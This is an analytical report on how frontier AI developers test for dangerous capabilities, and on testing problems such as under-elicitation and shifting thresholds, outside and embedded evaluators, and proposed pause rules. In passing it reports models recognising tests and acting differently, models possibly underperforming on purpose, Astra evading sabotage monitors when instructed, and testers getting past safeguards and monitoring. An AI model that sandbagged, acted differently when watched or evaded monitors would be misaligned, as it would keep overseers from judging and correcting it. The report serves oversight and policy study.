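Two companies with a "yes" in the table can put very different amounts of effort into testing. OpenAI gave GPT-5.5 up to 12 attempts at each of its hacking challenges, and Meta gave Muse Spark up to 30 on a similar set. But Meta ran its most sensitive weapons tests on an isolated system without outside tools, so it treated those results as a lower bound. Anthropic turned off extended thinking for its cyber tests, although it gave the model a separate tool for reasoning. Google DeepMind used RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning research tasks, but left out two that required internet access.

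Some of these choices are sensible, such as denying internet access to a model that might know how to build weapons. But each can lower the ability that the test measures, and outsiders can't easily tell by how much.

Time is another limit. OpenAI's outside tests also finished only after the model was in broad use inside the company, whereas Meta's finished before. Controlled trials take much longer than two or three weeks, which may be why no company reported one for its model in the table. Anthropic had run two such trials on Opus 4.6, and a laboratory trial coordinated by an industry group had included Gemini 2.5 Pro.

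The most striking gap is in independent review. The institute found no company among the nine that had hired outside experts to check whether its dangerous-capability tests were sound and whether it had interpreted the results reasonably.

Spending is even harder to compare, because the scorecards contain no testing budgets. The institute lists eight outside organisations that helped test Muse Spark or plan its tests, three for Gemini 3.1 Pro and one for Opus 4.7, yet Meta got the lowest grade of the three companies. Anthropic offers up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak, and OpenAI offered $25,000 for the first one to defeat GPT-5.5's biology safeguards. These figures are too small and incomplete to show which company invests most in finding danger.

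### Whether companies say what would change their minds

Developers can test thoroughly and still interpret the results generously, so it matters whether they say in advance which scores would count as dangerous. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard by McCaslin and colleagues, recommends this. Its 28 criteria for reporting chemical and biological tests cover matters such as how the testers drew out the model's abilities and how human experts did on the same questions.

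Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to three reports from spring 2025, on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro. They picked these companies because their reports were among the most detailed. For each company's best-documented test, the report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria for OpenAI, 11 of 23 for Anthropic and 5 of 19 for Google DeepMind.

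None of the three reports fully described its elicitation methods or stated concretely what results would have overturned its conclusion. Without such a criterion, almost any score is compatible with ruling out a dangerous capability. However, the reports came out before the standard existed, and poor documentation doesn't mean the tests themselves were bad.

In *AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (2025), Stein-Perlman, who runs the website AI Lab Watch, found that o3 had matched or clearly beaten human experts on three of OpenAI's four biology tests and had nearly saturated the fourth. OpenAI said its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but didn't explain why these scores placed o3 below that threshold.

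Google DeepMind compared Gemini 2.5 Pro only with its own earlier models. When Reed and colleagues added scores from human experts, Gemini scored higher than the experts on three of six tests and plausibly matched them on the others. The comparison is biased in the model's favor on at least one test, because the experts had answered a harder version.

Companies have become clearer in some areas and vaguer in others. *Model evals for dangerous capabilities*, a review from the time of Gemini 1.5, noted that Google DeepMind had no predetermined thresholds and called elicitation across the labs "quite basic". By 2026, Google DeepMind was comparing its results with alert thresholds, and OpenAI had set numerical thresholds in advance for some of the biology tests most relevant to its Critical level. Anthropic became vaguer on AI research. It judged Opus 4.7 partly from the trend in its models'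 capabilities and partly from its Responsible Scaling Officer's impression of how staff used the model, and didn't rely on task-based tests.

### When someone tests the same model again

Retesting gives the most direct evidence of under-elicitation. Stein-Perlman points out that on part of RE-Bench, Anthropic got 0.21 from Claude Sonnet 3.6, while METR had earlier got 0.51 from the same model. Anthropic's next model, Sonnet 3.7, scored 0.24 in Anthropic's test. The gap between the two testers' scores for Sonnet 3.6 was ten times the gap between Anthropic's scores for the two models. Anthropic noted that its scores weren't directly comparable with METR's.

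The number of attempts can matter just as much. Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, then recalculated it to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Extra attempts can produce a rise this large because a model with a 15 percent chance of succeeding on each independent attempt has about a 73 percent chance of succeeding at least once in eight. Anthropic planned to allow ten attempts on its own AI research tasks but later reported results from only one attempt.

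The format of a test can also hide progress. On the Virology Capabilities Test, OpenAI asked o3 and the older o1 to pick a single correct answer, and both scored 59 percent. SecureBio, the biosecurity organisation behind the test, later required both models to identify every correct answer. O3 scored 44 percent and o1 scored 35 percent, so the newer model had improved. SecureBio's recommended method came out after the o3 report, so OpenAI could hardly have followed it.

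In each of these cases, the developer's original result was less worrying than the later one. But Stein-Perlman says he cherry-picked the examples of poor elicitation because companies publish too little for a systematic analysis, and the o3 example comes from a paper whose purpose was to find reporting problems. These cases show that under-elicitation happens and can be large, but not how often.

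Outsiders have also found problems other than missed capabilities. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, reported that Muse Spark showed signs of recognising tests more often than any other model it had examined. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* (2026), follow-up work found that this affected the model's behaviour in 3 of 20 evaluations, none of them about dangerous capabilities. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Mehta Moreno and colleagues, 2026) describes how government testers found ways around Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards, and how a METR employee found new weaknesses in Anthropic's internal monitoring after three weeks of work.

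Other outside tests have broadly supported the developer's conclusions. Apollo found no evidence that GPT-5.5 posed a substantially higher risk of catastrophic scheming than earlier models, which was close to OpenAI's view. According to a 2026 post on Redwood Research's blog, METR broadly agrees with AI companies that their current risk assessments are reliable, though it is less certain than they are.

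This agreement is reassuring, but companies control much of what the public learns about testers' findings. Testers need OpenAI's approval to publish results from pre-release tests, and OpenAI has the final say over what its system card includes. Google DeepMind pays its testers for their time, says that payment doesn't depend on their conclusions, and publishes its own summaries of their findings. A tester that found more than the developer did might therefore be unable to say so publicly, at least until it could repeat the work on the released model.

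Outside testers also have limits. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* argues that evaluators can probably draw more capability out of a model than an amateur could, but perhaps not as much as a state. If so, evaluations that rule out a dangerous capability are less reliable at the higher thresholds, which concern state programmes.

### Similar scores and different conclusions

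Unusually, Meta's report includes results from the same chemistry and biology tests for its own model, Muse Spark, and for rival models. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored higher than Muse Spark on five of the ten tests in the report's summary, lower on four and the same on one. Yet Meta concluded that it couldn't rule out "high risk" capabilities in Muse Spark, while Google DeepMind placed Gemini 3.1 Pro below even its alert threshold.

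The two companies define their thresholds differently, and Google DeepMind also found that Gemini gave accurate and useful information but not sufficiently complete instructions for the critical stages of an attack. Still, two models that do about equally well on the same tests ended up on opposite sides of their companies' thresholds. This suggests that each company's judgement, or the wording of its threshold, can matter as much as the model's ability.

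Google DeepMind's conclusion also seems inconsistent with its earlier one. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing* (2025), also from AI Lab Watch, lists it among four companies that had recently said their most powerful models might have dangerous biology capabilities. Newer models are usually more capable, so it is hard to see why a later one would fall below the warning level. Fear of a halt isn't an obvious explanation, since Google DeepMind already had misuse safeguards for biology. A difference in definitions or in the version tested may explain the change, but outsiders can't tell which from the published summaries.

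### Were the safeguards ready?

The table lists the new levels that companies have said their models reached, or might have reached, since 2025. It leaves out later models that a company placed at the same level. The last three rows cover xAI and Meta, whose commitments to pause are weaker.

| Date | Company and model | What it declared | Precautionary? | Safeguards ready that day? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
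| 22 May 2025 | Anthropic, Claude Opus 4 | Possible help with weapons (ASL-3) | Yes | Yes, after Anthropic narrowed the security standard |
| Summer 2025 | OpenAI, its most powerful models | High in biology | Yes | Misuse: yes, with decent evidence. Security: claimed, with few details |
| Summer 2025 | Google DeepMind, its most powerful models | Possible dangerous biology capability | Yes | Claimed, with almost no evidence on misuse |
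| February 2026 | OpenAI, GPT-5.3-Codex | High in cyber | Yes | Disputed: a watchdog said required misalignment safeguards were missing |
| Spring 2026 | Anthropic, Claude Mythos Preview | Probable help with known weapons | No | Yes, already in use |
| 7 August 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Possible Critical in cyber | Yes | No; OpenAI paused work that fell short |
| 1 September 2026 | OpenAI, Astra | Critical in cyber | No | Yes, by OpenAI's account |
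| Summer 2025 | xAI, its most powerful model | Possible dangerous biology capability | Yes | Claimed, but doubtful |
| April 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark | Possible high risk in chemistry and biology | Yes | Yes, by Meta's account |
| July 2026 | Meta, Muse Spark 1.1 | The same, plus cyber | Yes | Yes, by Meta's account |

Companies have only once announced a possible threshold crossing while openly saying that their protections weren't ready. In nearly every other case, the company announced the danger and its protections against it together.

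Supporters of the rule can say that this is how it should work, because companies saw the thresholds coming and built the safeguards in time. OpenAI did warn in spring 2025, before it moved to High, that its models were close to the threshold. Critics can say that companies admit danger only once doing so would do them little harm. On that view, o3 may already have been past the threshold in April, and OpenAI waited to declare it until its safeguards were finished. The table fits both accounts, because it can't include a crossing that a company never declared.

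Readiness also depends on who judges it. For the 2025 biology designations, the AI Lab Watch post found decent evidence that Anthropic's and OpenAI's safeguards against misuse were fairly robust, but no complete safety case from either company. In its report, Google DeepMind didn't mention using classifiers to block dangerous answers. xAI said it had deployed "filters" without describing them, and its model didn't refuse direct requests about making sarin, a nerve agent. The post acknowledges that xAI may have intended its safeguards to be narrow.

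The security claims were weaker still. Google DeepMind said it had reached RAND's Security Level 2, as its framework recommended. The post called this credible but said current models needed Level 3. OpenAI didn't say which attackers it was protected against. xAI claimed that a motivated non-state attacker couldn't steal its critical model information, which the post called very implausible. A company that sets a low standard for its safeguards can report that a model has crossed a capability threshold with little risk of having to pause.

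### Companies with weaker commitments

Companies that wouldn't pause anyway don't test more thoroughly than others, which is evidence that fear of a pause isn't the main cause of thin testing. The Future of Life Institute found no procedure at xAI that links crossing a threshold to a decision about release. The company therefore had little to lose from a bad result, yet for Grok 4.1 it reported only two cyber tests, no tests of AI research ability, and no overall risk level. DeepSeek and Mistral had no published framework, and the institute found no dangerous-capability tests for their flagship models.

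This shows that companies can test poorly even when no pause rule discourages testing. It doesn't show that pause rules are harmless, because companies choose their own commitments. A company that cares little about catastrophic risk will probably skip both the tests and the promise to pause. Among companies that do care, the prospect of a costly halt could still weaken the tests.

Meta is more informative because its behaviour changed. *Meta Frontier AI Framework*, a commentary on the policy Meta published in 2025, described the policy's cyber thresholds as very high and its commitment as very general. That year Meta said it had tested its Llama 4 models for biological and cyber dangers but, as Stein-Perlman notes, didn't share the results. In April 2026, Meta published a report of more than 150 pages on Muse Spark and said the model without safeguards probably reached the company's high-risk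 level.

Meta's rule allows release only if safeguards reduce the remaining risk to "moderate or lower", and Meta said its safeguards met that standard. On one set of biology requests, the released Muse Spark refused 98 percent, compared with 95 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, 75 percent for GPT-5.4 and 59 percent for Gemini 3.1 Pro. But in a broader test of disallowed requests, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns succeeded against Muse Spark 45 percent of the time, compared with 38 percent for GPT-5.4 and 32 percent for Opus 4.6.

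Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers a follow-up model for which Meta again couldn't rule out high risk. Meta relied on the safeguards it had already built. In July, Meta's *Muse Spark 1.1 Evaluation Report* (2026) added cyber to the areas where Meta couldn't rule out high risk. This fits the worked example, in which a developer with reusable safeguards loses little by finding danger.

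Meta had released Llama 4's weights publicly and couldn't have made people who downloaded them use its filters. A worrying result would therefore have been much more awkward for the company, which may help explain its silence in 2025. Other possible reasons for the difference between the two releases are that Muse Spark came from a new group within Meta and was a more capable model, and that by 2026 California required large developers to publish summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments when they release a new model.

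### Do thresholds move as models approach them?

According to the Future of Life Institute, Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause unilaterally. Stelling and colleagues also found revisions that made commitments weaker or less specific without a clear justification. They warn that outsiders can't easily tell a sensible update from a retreat without a record of the changes and the reasons for them.

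Neither finding shows that companies moved particular thresholds because a model was about to reach them. The clearest dated examples come from Anthropic, which narrowed its security standard eight days before releasing Opus 4 and reworded its threshold for novel weapons two weeks before it judged that Mythos 5 did not reach it. Stein-Perlman gives a smaller example. Anthropic said that Claude Sonnet 3.7 had saturated a biology test, so the test could no longer rule out danger. It later reported that its Claude 4 models were below the test's threshold, without mentioning the earlier warning.

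There is less evidence from other companies. OpenAI declared Astra Critical under a framework it hadn't yet revised, which counts against the suspicion in that case. Google DeepMind has added manipulation and misalignment to its framework, so not all of its revisions have reduced what the framework covers. Anthropic may look worse than its rivals because it publishes a detailed list of changes that critics can check.

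### Telling avoidance from ordinary weakness

A developer that is trying hard can still publish a thin report, because its testers may have had only two weeks with the finished model or may not know how to do better. The Redwood Research post argues that tests of models' ability to act covertly are weak because the models probably recognise the tests, may underperform on purpose, and may be capable of more than the testers managed to draw out.

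Secrecy can also make good testing look poor. Charnock and colleagues list reasons why developers withhold information about the models they use internally, including fear of revealing their methods to competitors or helping attackers get around their safeguards. A developer that tested thoroughly might therefore publish the same vague summary as one that barely tested.

These explanations predict different patterns. A team that is short of time should run most of its tests less thoroughly, and do better when a launch is less rushed. A team that wants to avoid a finding should test least thoroughly where that finding would be most disruptive, for example on a threshold whose safeguards don't exist yet, and improve those tests once the safeguards are ready. Its scores might also cluster just below the threshold, as the factory auditors' readings did in Gujarat.

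Outside experts with plenty of time should do no better than the developer if evaluation methods are immature. If the problem is secrecy, a reviewer who sees the confidential records should find much better testing than the public report describes.

Readers can also compare a company's tests of dangerous abilities with the coding and reasoning benchmarks it advertises, where it wants high scores. If the company gives its model many attempts and the best tools on those benchmarks, but one attempt and basic tools on a similar test of dangerous ability, it can't attribute the difference to a lack of testing skill. Security might still explain part of it.

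The few cases on record aren't clear evidence of avoidance. METR's higher score on RE-Bench shows that better elicitation was possible, so immature methods can't fully explain Anthropic's result. But Anthropic's models were still far from its AI research thresholds, and a better score probably wouldn't have triggered a halt. Carelessness or lack of time seems a more likely explanation than avoidance. To run the same check near a threshold, where a company has more to lose, an outsider would need to know how many attempts, which tools and how much time the developer gave its model on each test. Reed and colleagues found no report that fully described its elicitation.

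## Ways to keep the pause from discouraging testing

Outsiders may never be able to prove why a developer tested lightly, but a better rule could make it harder or less rewarding to avoid finding danger. A developer under a safeguard-conditioned pause still chooses how hard to test, how to interpret the results and when to start building safeguards. Each proposed fix changes at least one of those choices. Most trials of these fixes were in 2026, at Anthropic and OpenAI.

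### Outside testers and the access they need

Outside testers reduce the developer's control over how thoroughly its model is tested. In the worked example, with a halt costing 500, the developer built safeguards once even minimal testing had a 65 percent chance of finding the danger. Suppose the developer's own light tests have a 30 percent chance of finding it, and an outside team has a 50 percent chance of finding whatever those tests miss. Their combined chance is 65 percent (0.3 + 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.65). The outside team doesn't need exceptional skill to help this much, as long as it can find what the developer's tests miss. If it gets only a restricted version of the model for a few days, it will probably miss much of what a hurried in-house team misses.

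*Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) considers what access outside testers need to miss fewer dangerous capabilities. With black-box access, testers can only send the model requests and read its answers, sometimes along with its written reasoning. This is still useful if the developer switches off refusals and filters, because testers can then tell whether a model can't answer or won't. With white-box access, they can also inspect the model's internal activity and train it on a dangerous task to see how good it gets. No company in the Future of Life Institute's comparison reported doing this training.

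Outsiders also need information about the model and enough time. Apollo Research and the British government's AI institute had less than a week to test Claude Sonnet 4.5. With longer access, testers can design tests for the particular model, fix the ones that don't work and run them again. Charnock and colleagues suggest that the fullest access might suit cases where the decision to release a model depends on the results, as it does under a pause rule.

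Developers have good reason to hesitate about letting in outside testers. A tester who learns how to defeat a model's safeguards could leak the method, and one who works for several companies could carry secrets between them. Supervising testers also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage these problems with precautions common in other industries, such as temporary accounts and secure rooms for reading documents.

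### Evaluators inside the company

In an embedded assessment, independent evaluators have roughly the same access as employees and usually work in the developer's offices. They can examine internal systems, question staff and read documents that the developer doesn't share outside the company.

*Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes two early attempts at embedded assessment. The first was METR's three-week test of Anthropic's internal monitoring in March 2026. In the second, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face breach. The investigators couldn't query the model involved or look directly at the relevant infrastructure data. They had so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

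Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to work continuously and publish detailed reports at least every three months. The developer could redact only narrowly defined sensitive information, and the evaluators would say whether the redactions affected their conclusions. Serious problems that the developer left unresolved would go to its board or a similar body.

These recommendations mainly concern how a company uses AI internally, including how it monitors its agents and whether its models are aligned. They wouldn't automatically raise the detection rate for biological weapons. But an evaluator with an employee's access could ask how many attempts the model got on each test, and which tests the company planned and then dropped. Published reports usually leave this out. With this information, the evaluator could challenge a company for interpreting its results too generously, as well as for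 testing too lightly.

On 12 September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, then made a similar promise. Anthropic has carried out much of its pledge. On 15 October, it announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and would publish its risk assessments.

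Six METR employees have office space, company hardware and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Grants Outside Evaluator METR Employee-Level Access In AI Safety Push*. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* adds that METR keeps the team's work from its other researchers, even those who work with Anthropic on other projects.

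Anthropic is creating three tiers of access, and most of its evaluators don't get what METR gets.

| Tier | What evaluators can examine | What they can publish | Evaluator named |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Narrow questions | Only what Anthropic approves | SecureBio |
| 2 | More information than tier 1 | Their findings, subject to redactions they can dispute publicly | None |
| 3 | Roughly what an employee assessing risk can see | Much the same as tier 2 | METR |

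SecureBio is reviewing the part of Anthropic's August Risk Report on chemical and biological weapons. So the outside reviewer for the threat that led to ASL-3 has the narrowest access and needs permission to publish. Anthropic said it would consider expanding both the access and the freedom to publish after the review.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, was an early test of METR's freedom. METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it wanted to avoid helping other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose that the redactions mattered, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

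METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on "well specified tasks" about twice as fast as a year earlier, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press story. Anthropic's AI research threshold also concerns a doubling of progress, but it uses progress from 2018 to 2024 as its baseline and covers more than well-specified tasks. The two questions are still close enough that an outside estimate makes it harder for Anthropic to interpret its internal evidence in its own favor. However, outsiders can't check the estimate, and METR said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

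It is much less clear how far OpenAI has carried out its pledge. The six-day investigation of the breach took place before Altman made the pledge. NDTV carried a Reuters report that both companies had sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, although Anthropic had recently become more open in the negotiations. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, welcomed the access both companies have given but thought it fell short of what they had promised, largely because they want to protect their intellectual property.

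### Who pays and who chooses

Anthropic pays Accenture, a consulting company, to evaluate it. When it announced this arrangement, Anthropic said that pooled or government funding would be better, according to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026). Anthropic also says evaluators shouldn't own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially. An evaluator with Anthropic as a major client would have trouble meeting that standard.

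In the Indian auditor trial, factories neither chose nor paid their auditors, and other technicians repeated some of the measurements. AI companies still choose their evaluators. An equivalent system for AI would pay evaluators from a common fund, assign them to companies, and have a second team repeat a sample of their tests.

METR has a different problem with independence. The critic SE Gyges argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (2026) that METR is too close to Anthropic, has too few staff, and has no authority that Anthropic can't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its employees have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works in a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff.

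A month after Gyges wrote, Anthropic published METR's terms, which address part of the criticism. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, so METR can embarrass the company even though it can't stop a launch. But six people can examine only a small part of what Anthropic does. A company that dislikes its evaluator can also decline to renew the arrangement, and evaluators who know this may be cautious about what they write.

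A legal duty would make outside scrutiny harder to cancel. Charnock and colleagues note that the European Union's code of practice calls for independent external evaluators, and that an Illinois law requires large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. The effect on testing depends on what these outsiders check, because an auditor who only confirms that a company followed its own plan will approve light testing if the plan called for it.

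### Making ignorance costly

Another fix is to put the burden of proof on the developer. The rule can require a safety case, or require safeguards whenever the developer can't rule out danger. Failing to find danger is then not enough to continue, so the developer gains less from testing lightly.

Suppose again that a model has a one-in-three chance of being dangerous before testing. Call that chance p, and let t be the highest chance of danger the rule tolerates after a clean result. The tests then need a detection rate of at least

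(p − t) / (p(1 − t)).

If the rule tolerates a 10 percent chance of danger, the tests must be able to find the danger 78 percent of the time when it is present. This rises to 98 percent for a tolerance of 1 percent and 99.8 percent for a tolerance of 0.1 percent. A developer that wants to continue therefore has a strong reason to test well.

The same numbers are why critics fear that every model would fail. Nobody can currently show that a test for biological weapons skills catches 98 percent of dangerous models, because there are hardly any known dangerous models to check it against. A strict rule could therefore become a general ban, which companies would try to get around or have repealed.

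A lenient rule has the opposite problem. Suppose a developer claims its tests catch 98 percent of dangerous models when they really catch 70 percent. By the developer's calculation, the remaining chance of danger is 1 percent, but the true figure is 13 percent. The developer has run its tests honestly and reported every score, and has overstated only how good the tests are. A developer can also argue that its safeguards would contain the danger, which raises the same dispute about the quality of the safeguards.

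Other industries have more experience with such arguments. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) describes how a 1975 study of American nuclear reactors broke a catastrophic failure down into smaller events, estimated how likely each was, and combined the estimates. This works when engineers can list most of the ways a system might fail. That is much harder for a language model, whose possible failures are more open-ended, and Jackson and colleagues find no consensus on the best method for AI. The European code asks for "state of the art" methods without defining them. Until there is more agreement, a developer can pick whichever method gives the answer it prefers.

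Outsiders could make it harder for developers to avoid finding danger by attacking the safety case. A hostile reviewer, for example, would ask where the 98 percent came from. Altman wants developers to agree on norms for this kind of review and to have it done by the time a model is first used, according to Mint's *Sam Altman joins OpenAI’s chief scientist Jakub Pachocki*.

Precautionary designation is simpler, because a developer that accepts the safeguards doesn't need to prove anything. It has also been tried more. It worked for Opus 4 and Astra, when the safeguards were ready or within reach, but had much less influence on Anthropic's higher thresholds, where they weren't. Penalizing ignorance therefore encourages testing only while the penalty is bearable. Beyond that point, the developer gains more by arguing that its doubts are small enough to ignore.

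### Safeguards that don't wait for a finding

Developers have less reason to avoid finding danger if they must have the safeguards whatever their tests show. A rule could require safeguards for every frontier model, or from a fixed date, as the Clean Air Act did for cars. Developers could then no longer choose when to start building safeguards, and most of the penalty for testing hard and reporting honestly would disappear.

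Both leading companies have moved partly in this direction. OpenAI now trains its frontier models without live internet access, regardless of capability test results. Anthropic has started to require tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, according to Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026), a Japanese report on Amodei's latest essay.

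Anthropic is also trying a waiting period. For 14 days after it finishes training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use that model for research meant to make the next generation more capable. It can still use the model for security and safety research if it judges that doing so is safe. The wait is meant to give human researchers time to study the new model before it is used to build a successor.

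The wait starts and ends regardless of what tests find. It also reduces the delay that thorough testing adds, because part of the company's research has to wait anyway during some of the weeks testers need. The wait doesn't have to delay a product launch, though, so testers may still face that deadline.

The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* objects that Anthropic itself decides which research counts as safety work and which improves capabilities. The same experiment can do both. For example, better elicitation can teach a company how to improve its models. Anthropic also decides which models advance the frontier. The waiting period therefore leaves less room for judgement about danger, but Anthropic still has some discretion over which research and models it covers.

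Default safeguards have other drawbacks. Some models won't need them, and biologists will have legitimate requests refused even when the model couldn't have helped anyone build a weapon. Defaults can also cover only known dangers for which safeguards already exist, and a developer whose safeguards are always on has less reason to look for new dangers.

A company can also set public goals without committing to a pause, as Anthropic does in its Frontier Safety Roadmap. Staff then risk nothing by reporting danger, but critics object that the company faces few consequences if it misses its goals.

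A fixed date answers this objection better than a goal does, because the requirement takes effect regardless of the test results and the company can't sell a model that doesn't meet it. But the company has to believe the date will hold. The carmakers got several postponements from the government, and a company that sets its own date can postpone it without anyone's permission.

### A trigger that is harder to understate

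On 22 November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed changing the measurement that triggers the safeguards. He suggested that developers adopt common limits based partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. According to *OpenAI scientist proposes industry AI limits tied to model intelligence metric* (2026), developers would promise not to cross a limit until their ability to understand and monitor AI reached a specific milestone. Pachocki thought AI could drive fundamental advances in training methods as soon as 2027, and monitoring might not keep up.

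A language model reads a passage and estimates, at each step, how likely each possible next token is. A token is a word or part of a word. Perplexity depends on the probabilities the model gave to the tokens that actually came next:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ),

where N is the number of tokens and pᵢ is the probability the model gave to the token at position i. A model that gave every correct token a one-in-four chance would have a perplexity of 4. A perfect predictor would have a perplexity of 1, so lower is better.

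On 30 November, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, included perplexity in a wider proposal. OpenAI called perplexity "our closest approximation of model IQ" and said it was the most promising basis for shared thresholds when used alongside other evaluations.

This would affect all three of the developer's choices. Developers already track prediction errors throughout training, because rising errors are a sign that a run is going wrong. Measuring these errors doesn't require drawing the ability out with tools or repeated attempts, so there is little room for under-elicitation. The result is a number, which is harder to explain away than an expert's impression of a model's biology answers. A company can also often forecast the number from the computing power and data it plans to use, so it would know well in advance when it needed the safeguards.

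But perplexity is hard to compare across companies. Suppose two models give the same passage the same probability, 1 in 2¹⁰⁰. If one company's system splits the passage into 50 tokens, its model's perplexity is 4. If the other splits it into 100 tokens, the perplexity is 2, although the models predict the text equally well. Developers could fix this by scoring every model per character on the same text, but a company might have trained its model on that text, so an independent tester would need to keep the passages secret and run the test.

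OpenAI has published scores for its own models as a first step. According to Under30CEO's *AI Development Speed Limits*, a second-hand account, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91 and the latest models below 0.8. Ordinary perplexity can't be less than 1, so these figures are presumably on another scale, such as its logarithm. Rivals would have to settle questions like this before they could share a limit.

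Perplexity also doesn't measure everything that makes a model dangerous. Under30CEO reports that Pachocki conceded it doesn't directly track the tasks people care about, and adds that reasoning techniques can make a model more capable without changing its score. A developer near a limit could therefore stop improving its model's predictions and spend the money on reinforcement learning or longer reasoning. The model could become much better at cyberattacks while its perplexity stayed the same. OpenAI's "other evaluations" might detect this, but they would require the choices about elicitation and interpretation that perplexity was supposed to avoid.

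The safeguard half of the proposal leaves even more to judgement. OpenAI wants the conditions for passing the first threshold to focus on monitorability, or how well people can tell what a model is doing. Astra could sometimes complete sabotage tasks undetected when researchers told it to evade the monitors, so monitorability is hard to test. A company that has reached the limit would have a reason to test its monitors lightly and count an ambiguous result as success.

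Constantin (2026) pointed out in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that OpenAI hasn't said where the first limit should be, who would check that companies respect it, or what would happen if a company didn't. So the only thing to try out for now is publishing the scores.

### Rules that rivals share

A halt sets a developer back partly because its competitors keep going. OpenAI said its September pause had "a real competitive cost", and complained that it increasingly makes safety decisions without knowing whether other companies follow comparable standards.

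If every company has to meet the same standard at the same threshold, a company that halts can lose its lead but can't be overtaken. But this works only if they all apply the threshold in the same way. A rival that tests lightly crosses the threshold without halting, and it gains more from doing so while its careful competitors are waiting. Unless companies also share the same tests, a shared rule could therefore make light testing more attractive to the least careful company.

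Reducing what a developer loses from a halt can also backfire, as the worked example showed, so shared rules are safest when combined with testing that the developer can't weaken.

Amodei proposed such a combination on the same day as OpenAI's post, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), which outlines five principles for American legislation. He still considers a pause in AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants companies to slow down enough to proceed safely. The table draws on Mynavi News's summary.

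| Principle | What the law would require | Likely effect on the developer's choices |
|---|---|---|
| Risk assessment | An assessment when a company starts training a new frontier model, starts using it internally or releases it | The company has to justify its interpretation earlier and more often |
| Testing and audits | Tests by the government or licensed outsiders, with power to block a model that poses unacceptable risks | Raises the minimum detection rate and takes the final judgement away from the company |
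| Embedded evaluators | Access similar to an employee's | Exposes light testing and generous interpretation |
| Waiting period | About 60 to 90 days before a much more capable model can help to improve the next one; the regulator could extend this | Gives testers time whatever the early results show |
| Standards tied to capability | Power to block training or deployment if a model reaches a threshold without matching safeguards | Rewards early work on safeguards, but also keeps a reason to avoid findings |

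The last principle is a safeguard-conditioned pause that somebody else enforces. Anthropic dropped its own version in February, partly because it distorted the company's judgement, and nine months later its chief executive asked for one that would bind every leading developer. These positions are consistent if the problem was that Anthropic had to pause alone and judge itself, but less so if the problem was that nobody knew how to build the safeguards, since a law wouldn't change that.

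Amodei also wants companies to remain liable for harm they cause through carelessness, even when they have followed the regulations. Developers would then lose more from missing a danger, which would give them a reason to test more than the law requires. Mowshowitz agrees about liability but doubts the other proposals will have much effect. He thinks a determined company could write a risk report that satisfies the rules without revealing much, and notes that Anthropic already has a framework for complying with California's law that is separate from its main policy.

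### Anthropic's delay

In the same essay, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the start of pre-training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January 2027, so that it could first improve alignment and better protect its model weights. Pre-training is the first and largest stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. According to Mynavi News, small-scale research continues, and Anthropic will wait longer if its safety and security work isn't good enough by January.

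Amodei said no particular incident or concern had prompted the delay, WPXI reported. That makes it unusual among the pauses of 2026, because it depends on safeguards but not on a finding of danger. There is no model to test yet, so Anthropic can't shorten the wait by testing lightly and could do so only by judging its own progress generously.

The delay coincided with the kind of staff shift that supporters of pauses had predicted. In recent months, Anthropic has moved dozens of technical employees to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that work on reinforcement learning, pre-training and running its models. It is moving more than 100 others. Anthropic might have done this without a delay, though.

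How much Anthropic gave up is unclear. Amodei called six weeks substantial, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But customers noticed little, since Anthropic released two new models on 9 November, according to Tech Trenches. Anthropic's shares rose 15.9 percent on the day of the essay, which suggests that the delay didn't alarm investors. The rise doesn't show that they welcomed it, because an index provider was adding the stock that day, which forced some funds to buy it.

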